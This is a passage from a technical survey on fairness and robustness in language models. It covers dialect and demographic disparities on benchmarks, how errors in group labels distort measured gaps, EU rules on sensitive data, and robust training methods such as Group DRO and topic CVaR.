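In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks into six varieties of English and gave them to three models. They used software that applies grammatical rules, such as turning "She is always studying" into "She always be studying" for African American English. The effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was usually small. With Singaporean English, which tended to cause the largest drops, its accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.6% on BoolQ and from 71.5% to 68.7% on MMLU.

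Pan and colleagues emphasize that, of the MMLU questions GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in standard English, it got 11.2% wrong in Singaporean English. This figure counts only the answers that got worse. Combined with the net loss of 2.8 points, it implies that about 8% of all the questions went from right to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to right. Some answers will change after any rewording, so the net loss is a better measure of the disparity.

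Even the net figures can mislead when the software changes only some of the questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.1 points lower on MMLU in Chicano English than in standard English, the largest drop for any variety, but the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 questions that the software changed, while the standard English score covers 11,672. The changed questions may be harder. Among questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English caused the smallest loss of the six varieties.

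Pan and colleagues suggest that this disparity could be the result of a shift, because these varieties are probably rare in training data. They had no access to GPT-4o-mini's training data, but they measured the perplexity of the questions under a model trained on FineWeb, a public corpus that doesn't appear to contain this kind of rewritten text. Perplexity rose substantially for the rewritten questions, and rose most for Singaporean English, as we would expect if rarity were the cause. This evidence is indirect, because nobody trained one of the tested models on more text in these varieties to see whether the gap closed.

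Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported much larger losses in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They used software to imitate the English of beginners with eight different first languages. On MMLU, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% to 73.7% with imitated French speakers' English and to 68.8% with imitated Arabic speakers' English. Severe typos in standard English lowered it only to 80.8%. The effect depended on the task, however. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 64.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed, from 74.7% to 74.1%.

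The versions of a question may not be equally answerable. Liu and colleagues chose the lowest level of proficiency to make the effect as large as possible, and simplifying an expert-level question to a beginner's grammar and vocabulary could remove information needed to answer it. All four models they tested did best on the French version and badly on the Arabic and Spanish ones. Lost information could produce that pattern, as could unfamiliar English, so part of the disparity between versions may come from the rewriting.

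Real writing avoids this problem but makes it harder to match the content. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) compromises by taking 174,000 real requests for writing help and producing controlled variants that differ in fluency. Across 34 open-weight models, response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The models tended to match the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, but did not copy its spelling mistakes. This disparity by fluency would not appear in a multiple-choice test.

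The size of a dialect disparity can also vary by subject. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert questions into African American English. Models gave less accurate answers and simpler explanations for these questions than for the standard versions. The disparities were largest in social science and the humanities.

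Results from text rewritten into African American English may understate the drop in performance. Pan and colleagues cite a study that found larger drops when people had written the African American English themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses recorded interviews with speakers from several regions and generations, because most earlier tests relied on synthetic or otherwise constrained text. It tests whether models can identify grammatical features and continue a conversation, which are different abilities from answering questions correctly.

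In *DialectLLM* (2026), even Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had difficulty identifying English dialects. That difficulty is not evidence of a disparity in answers between dialects or of a distribution shift. The paper argues that a model that can't recognize a user's dialect can't reliably understand the request, but a model could answer a Nigerian user's question correctly without knowing where the user is from.

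### Demographic groups in toxicity detection

Newer models also show disparities between groups in toxicity detection, the task that CivilComments tests. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares models on content about different identity groups. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini did best among the existing models, although neither was trained specifically for moderation. Most models had their highest accuracy on content about women, and most had very low accuracy on content about Jewish and Latino people.

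In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% across target groups and models. Part of a range like this is noise, as with worst-group accuracy. The study also asked models to identify which group a text targeted, and one small Llama model's accuracy differed by 42% between texts about Black people and texts about white people.

Both studies measured disparities but did not test for a shift. The pretraining data of models like Gemini and o4-mini is not public, so nobody outside the companies can check how much text about each group it contains. Some groups' examples may also be harder. *Something Just Like TRuST* suggests this for categories such as "other country", which combine many different groups.

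### What compression does to each group

A group's accuracy can also change when the model changes but the data doesn't. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). They usually check the compressed model with an average score. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy lost on each group with the accuracy lost overall, across 11 compression methods and three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

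One of their benchmarks, PopQA, asks factual questions and has labels for how well known each fact is. For each group g, they calculated the share of the original accuracy that remained after compression:

r_g = (accuracy of the compressed model on g) / (accuracy of the original model on g)

They then subtracted r, the same ratio for the whole dataset. Suppose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on well-known facts and from 20% to 18% on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. The model keeps 80% of its accuracy on well-known facts, 90% on obscure ones and about 83% overall. Subtracting the overall ratio gives about −3 percentage points for well-known facts and +7 for obscure ones.

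The real results had the same pattern. The original models were about 30 points more accurate on well-known facts than on the others, and compressed models were also more accurate on well-known facts unless compression had ruined them. But in almost every case, the models lost a larger proportion of their accuracy on well-known facts. The difference was small with 4-bit quantization, where every group's ratio was within 5.3 points of the overall ratio. With a form of pruning that keeps a fixed number of parameters in each small block, the ratio for obscure facts was 22.7 to 39.5 points above the overall ratio, and the ratio for well-known facts was 3.6 to 14.4 points below it.

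The pattern was less consistent on a second benchmark of facts, so it may not hold in general. The ratio can also be misleading about which group is worse off, because a group can keep most of its accuracy and still have the lowest accuracy. In the example, the compressed model is right on only 18% of the obscure facts.

The disparity between well-known and obscure facts may reflect how often each fact appears in the pretraining data, but Wu and colleagues grouped the facts by popularity and did not count them in a corpus. The change after compression is not caused by a distribution shift, because the training and test data stay the same.

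An average can hide such changes. On WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes, one 3-bit method barely changed a model's overall score, but it made the model about 6 points more likely to prefer the stereotypical answer in examples about men and about 4 points less likely in examples about women.

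## Where group labels come from and how errors in them change the result

A group's accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels used to sort examples into groups. In the text datasets of WILDS, the labels came from user accounts, software repositories and crowdworkers. Testers also use keyword lists, estimates based on names and addresses, and language models. Any of these methods can put examples in the wrong group. These errors can make the measured gap between groups smaller or larger than the true gap, depending on which examples are misplaced.

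### Whose attribute the label describes

*Civil Comments* research has used group labels for the people who write online comments, the people mentioned in them, and the raters who decide whether they are toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) notes that some researchers had studied commenters' identity, and that others had used commenters' dialect as a proxy for identity. The paper itself studies raters, and had hundreds of people from specific identity groups label the comments.

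What a tester can conclude depends on whom the group labels describe. The identity labels in CivilComments describe the people a comment mentions, not the person who wrote it, so they can't show whether a model is less accurate on comments written by Muslims. Labels for writers are harder to check, because most comments don't reveal the writer's religion, while anyone can reread a comment to see whether it mentions Muslims.

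### Metadata, crowdworkers and keywords

Metadata, such as a username, a repository name or a date, takes almost no work to collect and is usually accurate. Errors arise when a tester uses it to infer something it doesn't record. A family may share one Amazon account, so one username can represent several people. An IP address can show roughly where someone is connecting from, but not which dialect they speak. Metadata also rarely includes attributes such as race or religion.

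For CivilComments, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*) asked crowdworkers questions such as which genders or races a comment referred to, with a fixed list of answers for each question. The full dataset has 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, about 450,000 of which also have identity labels. Borkan and colleagues selected some comments for identity labelling using models built from earlier rounds, so that workers would see identity content often enough. The identity-labelled comments are therefore not a random sample, and they may overrepresent the kinds of mention that those models could find.

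The dataset stores each identity label as the share of annotators who thought the comment mentioned that identity. Up to ten people labelled most comments. Researchers often convert the share to a yes or no by majority vote, as *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) does. If four of ten annotators think a comment refers to Muslims, the comment then counts as not mentioning them.

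Raters often appear to disagree about group labels. In *TIDE* (2023), raters who labelled identities in CivilComments without help had an agreement score of 0.40. When software suggested identity groups based on the terms in each comment, the score rose to 0.76. The labels may not have become more accurate, because raters who see the same suggestion can make the same mistake.

A keyword rule applies one list of terms to every comment, so it is cheap and consistent. But a rule that matches "black" will also flag comments about black coffee, and one that matches "gay" or "atheist" will miss phrases such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". Borkan and colleagues give these last two phrases as examples of what human annotators can catch, but they left a systematic comparison of their labels with keyword matching to later work.

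### Asking people about unrecorded variables

A fixed list includes only groups that someone thought of in advance. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked an open question instead. They took 4,000 images of handwritten digits, rotated about 10% of them and partly covered another 10%. Crowdworkers saw each image with its correct digit and, without being told which transformations were possible, answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?"

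Software converted people's written descriptions into vectors, placing similar descriptions close together. Srivastava and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to do well even on the set of similar examples where it performed worst. On a test set of only rotated digits, it reached 48% accuracy, compared with 43% after ordinary training and 52% when training used the true transformations. When they shuffled the descriptions among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from the content of the descriptions.

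The result was weaker on records of New York police stops, where the model predicted whether a stop led to an arrest. It was trained mostly on stops in Manhattan and tested only on stops in Brooklyn. Crowdworkers read a description of each stop and its outcome, then wrote what they thought had led to the outcome. Using their answers in training raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%.

Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the crowdworkers' answers contained information about location. A model could identify the borough 61.3% of the time from the recorded features, and 64.8% of the time when it also had the answers. But it was right 65.9% of the time when it had the recorded features and the arrest outcome. Because the crowdworkers had seen the outcome, their answers may have added little information about location beyond the outcome itself. Answers like these can help in training, but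 they aren't accurate enough about location to be used to measure a model's accuracy on stops in Brooklyn.

### Classifiers and language models as annotators

When nobody has recorded an attribute, testers often estimate it from something else. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that US financial regulators have used, estimates a person's race from their surname and address:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(address | race)

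The terms on the right come from census data. The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six language models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race. On samples balanced by race, the models identified race from names with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). In other settings, accuracy was 99.2% for Indian members of parliament from reserved constituencies, 74.0% for caste in Indian land records and 64.3% for religious sect among Lebanese voters.

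A model may recall a well-known person's group label instead of guessing it. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) took many of its race labels for authors from language models that chose among fixed options. A manual check of race and gender labels found errors for 2 of 200 authors.

Group labels are much harder to infer from anonymous posts. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of authors from the text of their posts and was right 79% of the time. But 79% of the authors in the panel were white, so always guessing "white" would have been right about as often. Claude recognized 96% of the white authors and was close to chance on every other group. These labels would be useless for measuring a model's accuracy on posts by Black or Hispanic authors.

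Models also rely on stereotypes about how people write. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on texts whose style did not match the author's age, and found that the models misjudged the age. Formal writing often does come from older people, so a test on ordinary text can make age labels based on style look more reliable than they are.

Language models can also stand in for the members of a group by predicting what the group would think of an example, for instance what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with the judgments of at least 50 members of each group on 120 comments. For women, one prediction from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments.

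A few votes give only a rough estimate of a group's opinion. If 30% of a group finds a comment toxic, one member's yes-or-no vote, taken as an estimate of that percentage, has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 percentage points. The average of five votes still has a typical error of about 20 points.

Amin and colleagues also found that, on a second dataset, a model's error grew as the groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were significantly better than most models at predicting how the judgments of men and non-binary people would differ from one comment to the next. Letting models reason at length before answering sometimes made their predictions worse, because they applied a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group thought.

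### How label errors shrink a gap

The effect of wrong labels on a measured gap is easiest to calculate when the errors have nothing to do with whether the model is right. Let a_A and a_B be the model's true accuracies on groups A and B. Suppose a share p of the examples labelled B truly belong to B, and a share r of the examples labelled A also truly belong to B. Suppose too that, within each true group, the model does equally well on examples with right and wrong labels. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

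accuracy on examples labelled A = (1 − r) a_A + r a_B

accuracy on examples labelled B = (1 − p) a_A + p a_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (p − r) × (a_A − a_B)

For example, suppose true accuracy is 90% on A and 70% on B, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.05. Measured accuracy is then 89% on A and 74% on B, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 15, and worst-group accuracy is overstated by 4 points. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives the same kind of mixture for the share of positive cases that a classifier finds in each group.

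A tester who knows p and r can divide the measured gap by p − r to recover the true gap. But this also divides the margin of error by p − r, so the corrected gap is very uncertain when p − r is small.

Labelling errors shrink the measured gap between two groups most when one group is rare. Suppose a dataset contains groups A and B, and a labelling method is right for 95% of the members of each. If B makes up 10% of the data, about a third of the examples labelled B really belong to A, and a 20-point gap is measured as 13.5 points. If B makes up 1% of the data, 84% of the examples labelled B belong to A, and the same gap is measured as about 3 points.

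The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose again that B is 10% of the data, and that 5% of all examples are mislabelled. If all the mislabelled examples are members of A labelled B, the 20-point gap appears as 13.3 points. If they are all members of B labelled A, it appears as 18.9 points, because every example labelled B then belongs to B. This helps explain why, in some conditions, the best labelling method for measuring a gap is the one whose errors fall most unequally on the two groups, a result that Awasthi and colleagues call surprising.

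A strict method that labels an example B only at very high confidence therefore has an advantage for rare groups. But it also leaves fewer examples of B, which makes the measurement noisier. Those examples may also be the most stereotypical members of B, in which case the calculation no longer applies.

### Errors related to correctness

The formula can't produce a measured gap larger than the true one, because p − r is never more than 1, but real labels often do. Awasthi and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data and measured the difference between men and women in the share of high earners it found. The true difference was 11.5 points. They then replaced the recorded gender with guesses from seven classifiers, each 82% to 85% accurate. The measured difference ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points and was larger than the true one for six of the seven classifiers.

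*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which wrong group labels exaggerate a gap. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and rejects everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, and so measures a gap of 100 points. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the formula gives a gap of only 16 points. It fails because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan decision.

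The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a tester labels writers as speakers of a dialect when their posts contain many of its distinctive spellings, and the tested model has trouble with those spellings. Dialect speakers who write in standard English are then counted in the other group and raise its accuracy, so the accuracy gap between the groups looks larger than it is. Label errors can also hide a gap. If a toxicity classifier makes most of its mistakes on texts that refer to a group indirectly, a keyword rule will miss those references and count the mistakes under texts that don't mention the group. The gap then shrinks, and it could even change sign.

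One remedy is to use probabilities instead of firm labels. In the lending example, each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and each person in the poor neighbourhood counts as 0.3 of a member of A and 0.7 of a member of B. The weighted approval rates are then 70% for A and 30% for B, which match the true rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes the same substitution for other measures of performance.

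But the weighted method works only if people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval regardless of group. Suppose the lender approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one. The true gap is 30 points, but the weighted method gives 21.6. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) makes the general point that the weighted estimate is necessarily biased if decisions depend on race beyond what the other recorded features explain. That dependence is often what an auditor wants to detect.

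A better classifier can't solve the problem by itself either. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if no dataset contains the features, the correct answers and the true groups together, a case with no gap can look the same to a tester as a case with the largest possible gap. The tester therefore needs at least some examples with reliable group labels. With a random sample of them, the tester can estimate p and r and check whether the model does equally well on examples with right and wrong group labels.

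### Who chooses the groups

Even with perfect labels, an evaluation can't detect a failure on a group that nobody defined. Borkan and colleagues wanted their list of identities to be broad, but they didn't try to make it comprehensive. They also wanted identities that crowdworkers could recognize accurately and that had enough examples to give meaningful results. Their list includes physical, intellectual and psychiatric disabilities, but none of the eight identities that WILDS uses for its worst-group accuracy is a disability. A classifier could therefore fail on comments about disabled people without lowering its score.

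A group label can also hide differences within the group. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, on template sentences. For each identity term, they calculated how often a toxic sentence without the term got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence with it. The figure should be close to 100%. It was 43% for "homosexual", 57% for "gay" and 67% for "lesbian", but 99% for "queer" and nearly 100% for "lgbtq". A single LGBTQ label would have combined these results into one figure.

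Failures may also depend on attributes other than identity. On real comments, the same version of the classifier showed more bias in comments under 100 characters than in comments of all lengths, a difference that a tester with only identity labels would have missed.

Combining labels can reveal some hidden failures, but label errors accumulate. If labels for race and gender are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right for only 81% of examples. The combined group is also rarer than either of the two groups that define it, which increases the shrinkage calculated above.

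People also disagree about which categories to use. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* gave its models seven options for race and three for gender, so an author who would describe themselves differently still had to be placed in one of them. Categories that suit one country may not suit another, which is why Dasanaike used caste in India and religious sect in Lebanon. Asking people to describe themselves avoids guessing, but fixed options still limit them to categories someone else chose. Free-text answers remove that limit, but the tester then has to decide which answers belong together. There may be no neutral way to do this, so it seems best for testers to publish the questions they asked and how they merged the answers.

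### Legal limits on sensitive labels

Laws against discrimination can require evidence that privacy rules make hard to collect. Chen and colleagues write that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but generally can't require applicants to state their race. Regulators have used BISG to estimate it instead, and one such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that BISG tends to exaggerate disparities.

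Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest and has a basis in law.

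The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, on the grounds that many kinds of biased systems can cause harm, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The new rule, Article 4a, replaced the earlier one when the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (copy of the published law in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It does not require the newly included companies to test for bias.

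Using the data must be strictly necessary, and Article 4a sets six conditions. Several of them bear directly on how someone could measure robustness:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be unable to do the job. A company may therefore have to explain why text rewritten into a dialect, for example, would not be enough.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. A company that relies on this exception could not publish the labels as a benchmark for others to use.
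- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may then need to collect new labels to test a later model.

The remaining conditions concern security, limits on reuse, and records of why the processing was necessary.

In January 2026, EU data protection authorities recommended allowing the extension only where the risk from bias was serious enough, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that civil society groups objected to broader collection of sensitive data, while legislators considered reducing bias a public interest comparable to data protection. De Smedt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the final agreement restored the requirement of strict necessity.

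The argument for collecting group labels is that the test is impossible without them, and that poor substitutes can lead to false accusations or false reassurance. Awasthi and colleagues add that even preliminary evidence of bias can persuade an organization to pay for a more careful evaluation. They also warn that misgendering people can cause them substantial harm, that a company may later repurpose a model it built to infer demographics for an internal audit, and that inferring attributes can expose people who chose not to disclose them.

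Asking a small sample of people to describe themselves seems a reasonable compromise in many cases. It requires far less sensitive data than labelling every user, and it gives testers reliable labels for checking an estimate. However, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a small sample will contain few members of the rarest groups.

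## Training with group labels and training without them

Developers can use group labels to train a model as well as to test it. If the model does badly on a labelled group, they can give that group more weight in training. But labelling every training example is expensive, so researchers have also developed methods that infer the groups. Methods that use labels have worked well in some cases of subpopulation shift but rarely in domain generalization. Most methods that infer groups still use some group labels before the final test.

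### How Group DRO works

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g, and p_g for that group's share of the training data. The two objectives are

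ordinary training: minimize Σ p_g L_g(θ)

Group DRO: minimize max_g L_g(θ)

No mixture of the groups can have a higher loss than the worst group, so this also limits the model's loss on any mixture.

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset at each step would be too slow. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that needs only a small batch of examples at a time. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step has three parts:

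1. Compute the model's loss on the batch, separately for each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small positive number, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight.

Suppose groups A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After one step, B's weight is about 0.52. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, B's weight would reach 0.73. As the model improves on B, the difference in losses shrinks and B's weight grows more slowly. If B's loss falls below A's, B's weight decreases.

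Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm's error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses, which have no local minimum worse than the best one. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments. The algorithm took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

A simpler alternative fixes the weights in advance, for example by weighting each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. With convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as Group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. With non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two examples in which the Group DRO solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on both, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

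### The experiment on MultiNLI

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of the contradictions with words such as "never", so a model can score well on average by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Such a model tends to fail when the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

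Sagawa and colleagues divided the examples into six groups, based on which of the three answers was correct and whether the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A keyword rule was enough to label the groups. The training set had 206,175 examples, but in only 1,521 of them did the second sentence contain one of these words and follow from the first. The researchers made the test set larger than usual, at 30% of the data, to measure accuracy on the rare groups.

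They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, with both methods, for either 3 or 20 passes through the data.

| Training method | Passes | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training | 3 | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 81.4% | 77.7% |

After 20 passes through the training data, Group DRO made almost no difference. Both models were right on at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so every group's training loss was close to zero and Group DRO had no worst-off group to favour. The models had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. After 3 passes, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Neither model had fitted all the training examples by then, so the choice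 of which errors to reduce affected the test results.

Fixed weights did not help on this dataset. In a further comparison with more settings, training that sampled every group equally often had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO. The researchers attribute the poor result of equal sampling to too much emphasis on the rarest group, which the model fitted very closely while it fitted the others less well.

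Small groups are also easier to overfit, so a low training loss on one is weaker evidence of a low test loss. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by the researcher. On a set of bird photographs where the smallest group had 56 images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Group DRO can tolerate some errors in the labels. In one experiment, a model predicted hair colour from face photographs, and the relevant groups depended on gender. The researchers replaced the gender label with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. With these labels, group DRO achieved a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the true groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% after ordinary training. Labels may therefore help reduce a gap between groups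 even when they are too inaccurate to measure it.

### Why robust training rarely helped in WILDS

Koh and colleagues tested Group DRO on all ten WILDS datasets, and CORAL and IRM on nine of them. CORAL and IRM are designed to make a model rely on patterns that hold in every domain. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the statistics of the model's internal representations. IRM penalizes representations for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The results on the three datasets of text or code were as follows.

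| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon reviews, 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Py150, class and method names in new repositories | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

Group DRO also scored below ordinary training on the other seven datasets, though some differences were within the variation between runs. The only gain outside CivilComments was a small one for CORAL on wildlife photographs.

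CivilComments is the only dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. All its test groups appear in the training data, so giving more weight to the rare ones can improve the model's performance on them. In the other datasets, the test data come from domains or periods that are missing from training. Group DRO's objective covers only mixtures of the training domains, which don't include a new domain. In the WILDS dataset of tumour images, for example, the method gives the most weight to the training hospital with the highest loss. That hospital's images may just be hard to classify, in which case the extra weight doesn't improve performance on a hospital outside the training data.

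Even on CivilComments, most of the gain didn't depend on identity labels. Group DRO reached 70.0% with four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, with no identity labels in training, reached 69.2%. The 0.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the label for mentions of Black people slightly improved accuracy on those comments but reduced it on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Using 512 groups, one for each combination of toxicity and the eight identities, gave similar results.

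CORAL and IRM also seem to have gained from equal sampling across the four groups. Koh and colleagues built both methods on top of this sampling, which reached 66.2% by itself.

### Inferring topics in a language model's training text

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is impractical for a large corpus of mixed text. Oren and colleagues designed topic CVaR for this case. They kept 500,000 sentences of Yelp reviews in the training data and added increasing amounts of news. A little news helped, but 90% news raised perplexity on reviews from 32 to 43. Topic CVaR was meant to reduce this rise without using labels to identify the reviews.

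One option is to minimize the average loss on the worst fraction α of sentences, the same quantity that gives the pessimistic label-free bound on a group's loss. When Oren and colleagues tried this, perplexity rose above 80. The worst sentences were often garbled text, and the model learned to give probability to garbled text. Topic CVaR limits the choice to whole topics:

1. Software sorts the training sentences into ten topics according to their words.
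2. A simple model that predicts each word from the one before it estimates how unpredictable each topic is.
3. During training, the method tracks the language model's average loss on each topic and subtracts the estimate from step 2.
4. It ranks the topics by this excess loss. Starting from the worst, it gives each topic a weight equal to its share of the data divided by α, until the weights add up to 1.
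5. The language model then learns mainly from the topics that received weight.

Suppose α is 0.2 and three topics, from worst to best, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the text. The first gets a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The second could get up to 0.2/0.2 = 1, but only 0.5 is left, so it gets 0.5 and the third gets nothing. Each sentence in the first topic then counts five times as much as in ordinary training, and each sentence in the second counts 2.5 times as much. In practice, the researchers kept a small minimum weight for every topic to make training more stable.

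The subtraction in step 3 matters because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose the model's loss is 120 on a news topic whose best achievable loss is 115, and 60 on a review topic whose best achievable loss is 45. Without the subtraction, the method would concentrate on news, where the loss can fall by only 5, instead of reviews, where it can fall by 15. Oren and colleagues confirmed that the version without the subtraction focused almost entirely on news and did worse on reviews.

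When the training data was 10% reviews and 90% news, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, half of the 11-point increase caused by adding so much news. The result was close to that of a version that used the true source of each sentence. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which weren't in the training data. Hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews, so this is evidence that topic CVaR helps with domain generalization when the new domain is close to one in the training data.

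The researchers used some information about the target. They set α from the true share of reviews, with a minimum of 0.2, and tuned the training settings for both methods on Yelp data. Every value of α they tried beat ordinary training on the 90% news mixture, but a poor choice left perplexity 2 to 3 points higher than with the best value. Someone who didn't know how the model would be used would have no direct way to choose it.

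### Setting the mix of pretraining text

Developers of larger models face the same problem when they decide how much of the pretraining corpus should come from each source. *DoReMi*, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses Group DRO to set these proportions. It trains a small reference model on a default mixture, then trains a second small model with Group DRO, treating each source as a group and measuring how far the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's. The reference model has the same role as the estimate of difficulty in topic CVaR. Finally, the method averages the group weights over the second model's training and uses the averages as the mixture for a much larger model.

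In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues found the weights with a 280-million-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On The Pile, the larger model's average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. It matched the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the general problem in a survey of such methods. If k is the list of sampling weights and θ(k) is the model that results from training with them, the developer wants

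k* = the k that minimizes L_val(θ(k))

where L_val is the loss on a validation set, which is data held out for making choices before the final test. Evaluating a single k exactly would mean pretraining a full model. Many methods therefore use a small proxy model and assume that a mixture that is good for the small model is also good for the large one. Chen and colleagues note that this introduces some bias, which developers accept in exchange for lower cost.

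Simple rules for setting each domain's share of the training data take almost no computation and remain common. One is to raise each share p_i to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 1, the shares stay the same, and as T grows they become more equal. For a corpus with 90% of its text in one language and 10% in another, T = 2 gives a mixture of 75% and 25%. mmBERT, a multilingual model from 2025, was trained with T rising in stages from 1.43 to 3.33. In the two-language example, that would raise the rarer language's share from about 18% to 34%. Raising T can repeat the same few documents in a rare language too many times, so a method called UniMax limits the number of repetitions.

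Other recent methods estimate how useful each domain is. UtiliMax, from 2025, treats the mixture like an investment portfolio and balances the expected usefulness of the domains against risk. It gets its estimates from compute-intensive experiments on individual domains. A companion method, MEDU, replaces those experiments with estimates from an existing language model. Dynamic methods change the mixture during training in response to losses or other signals.

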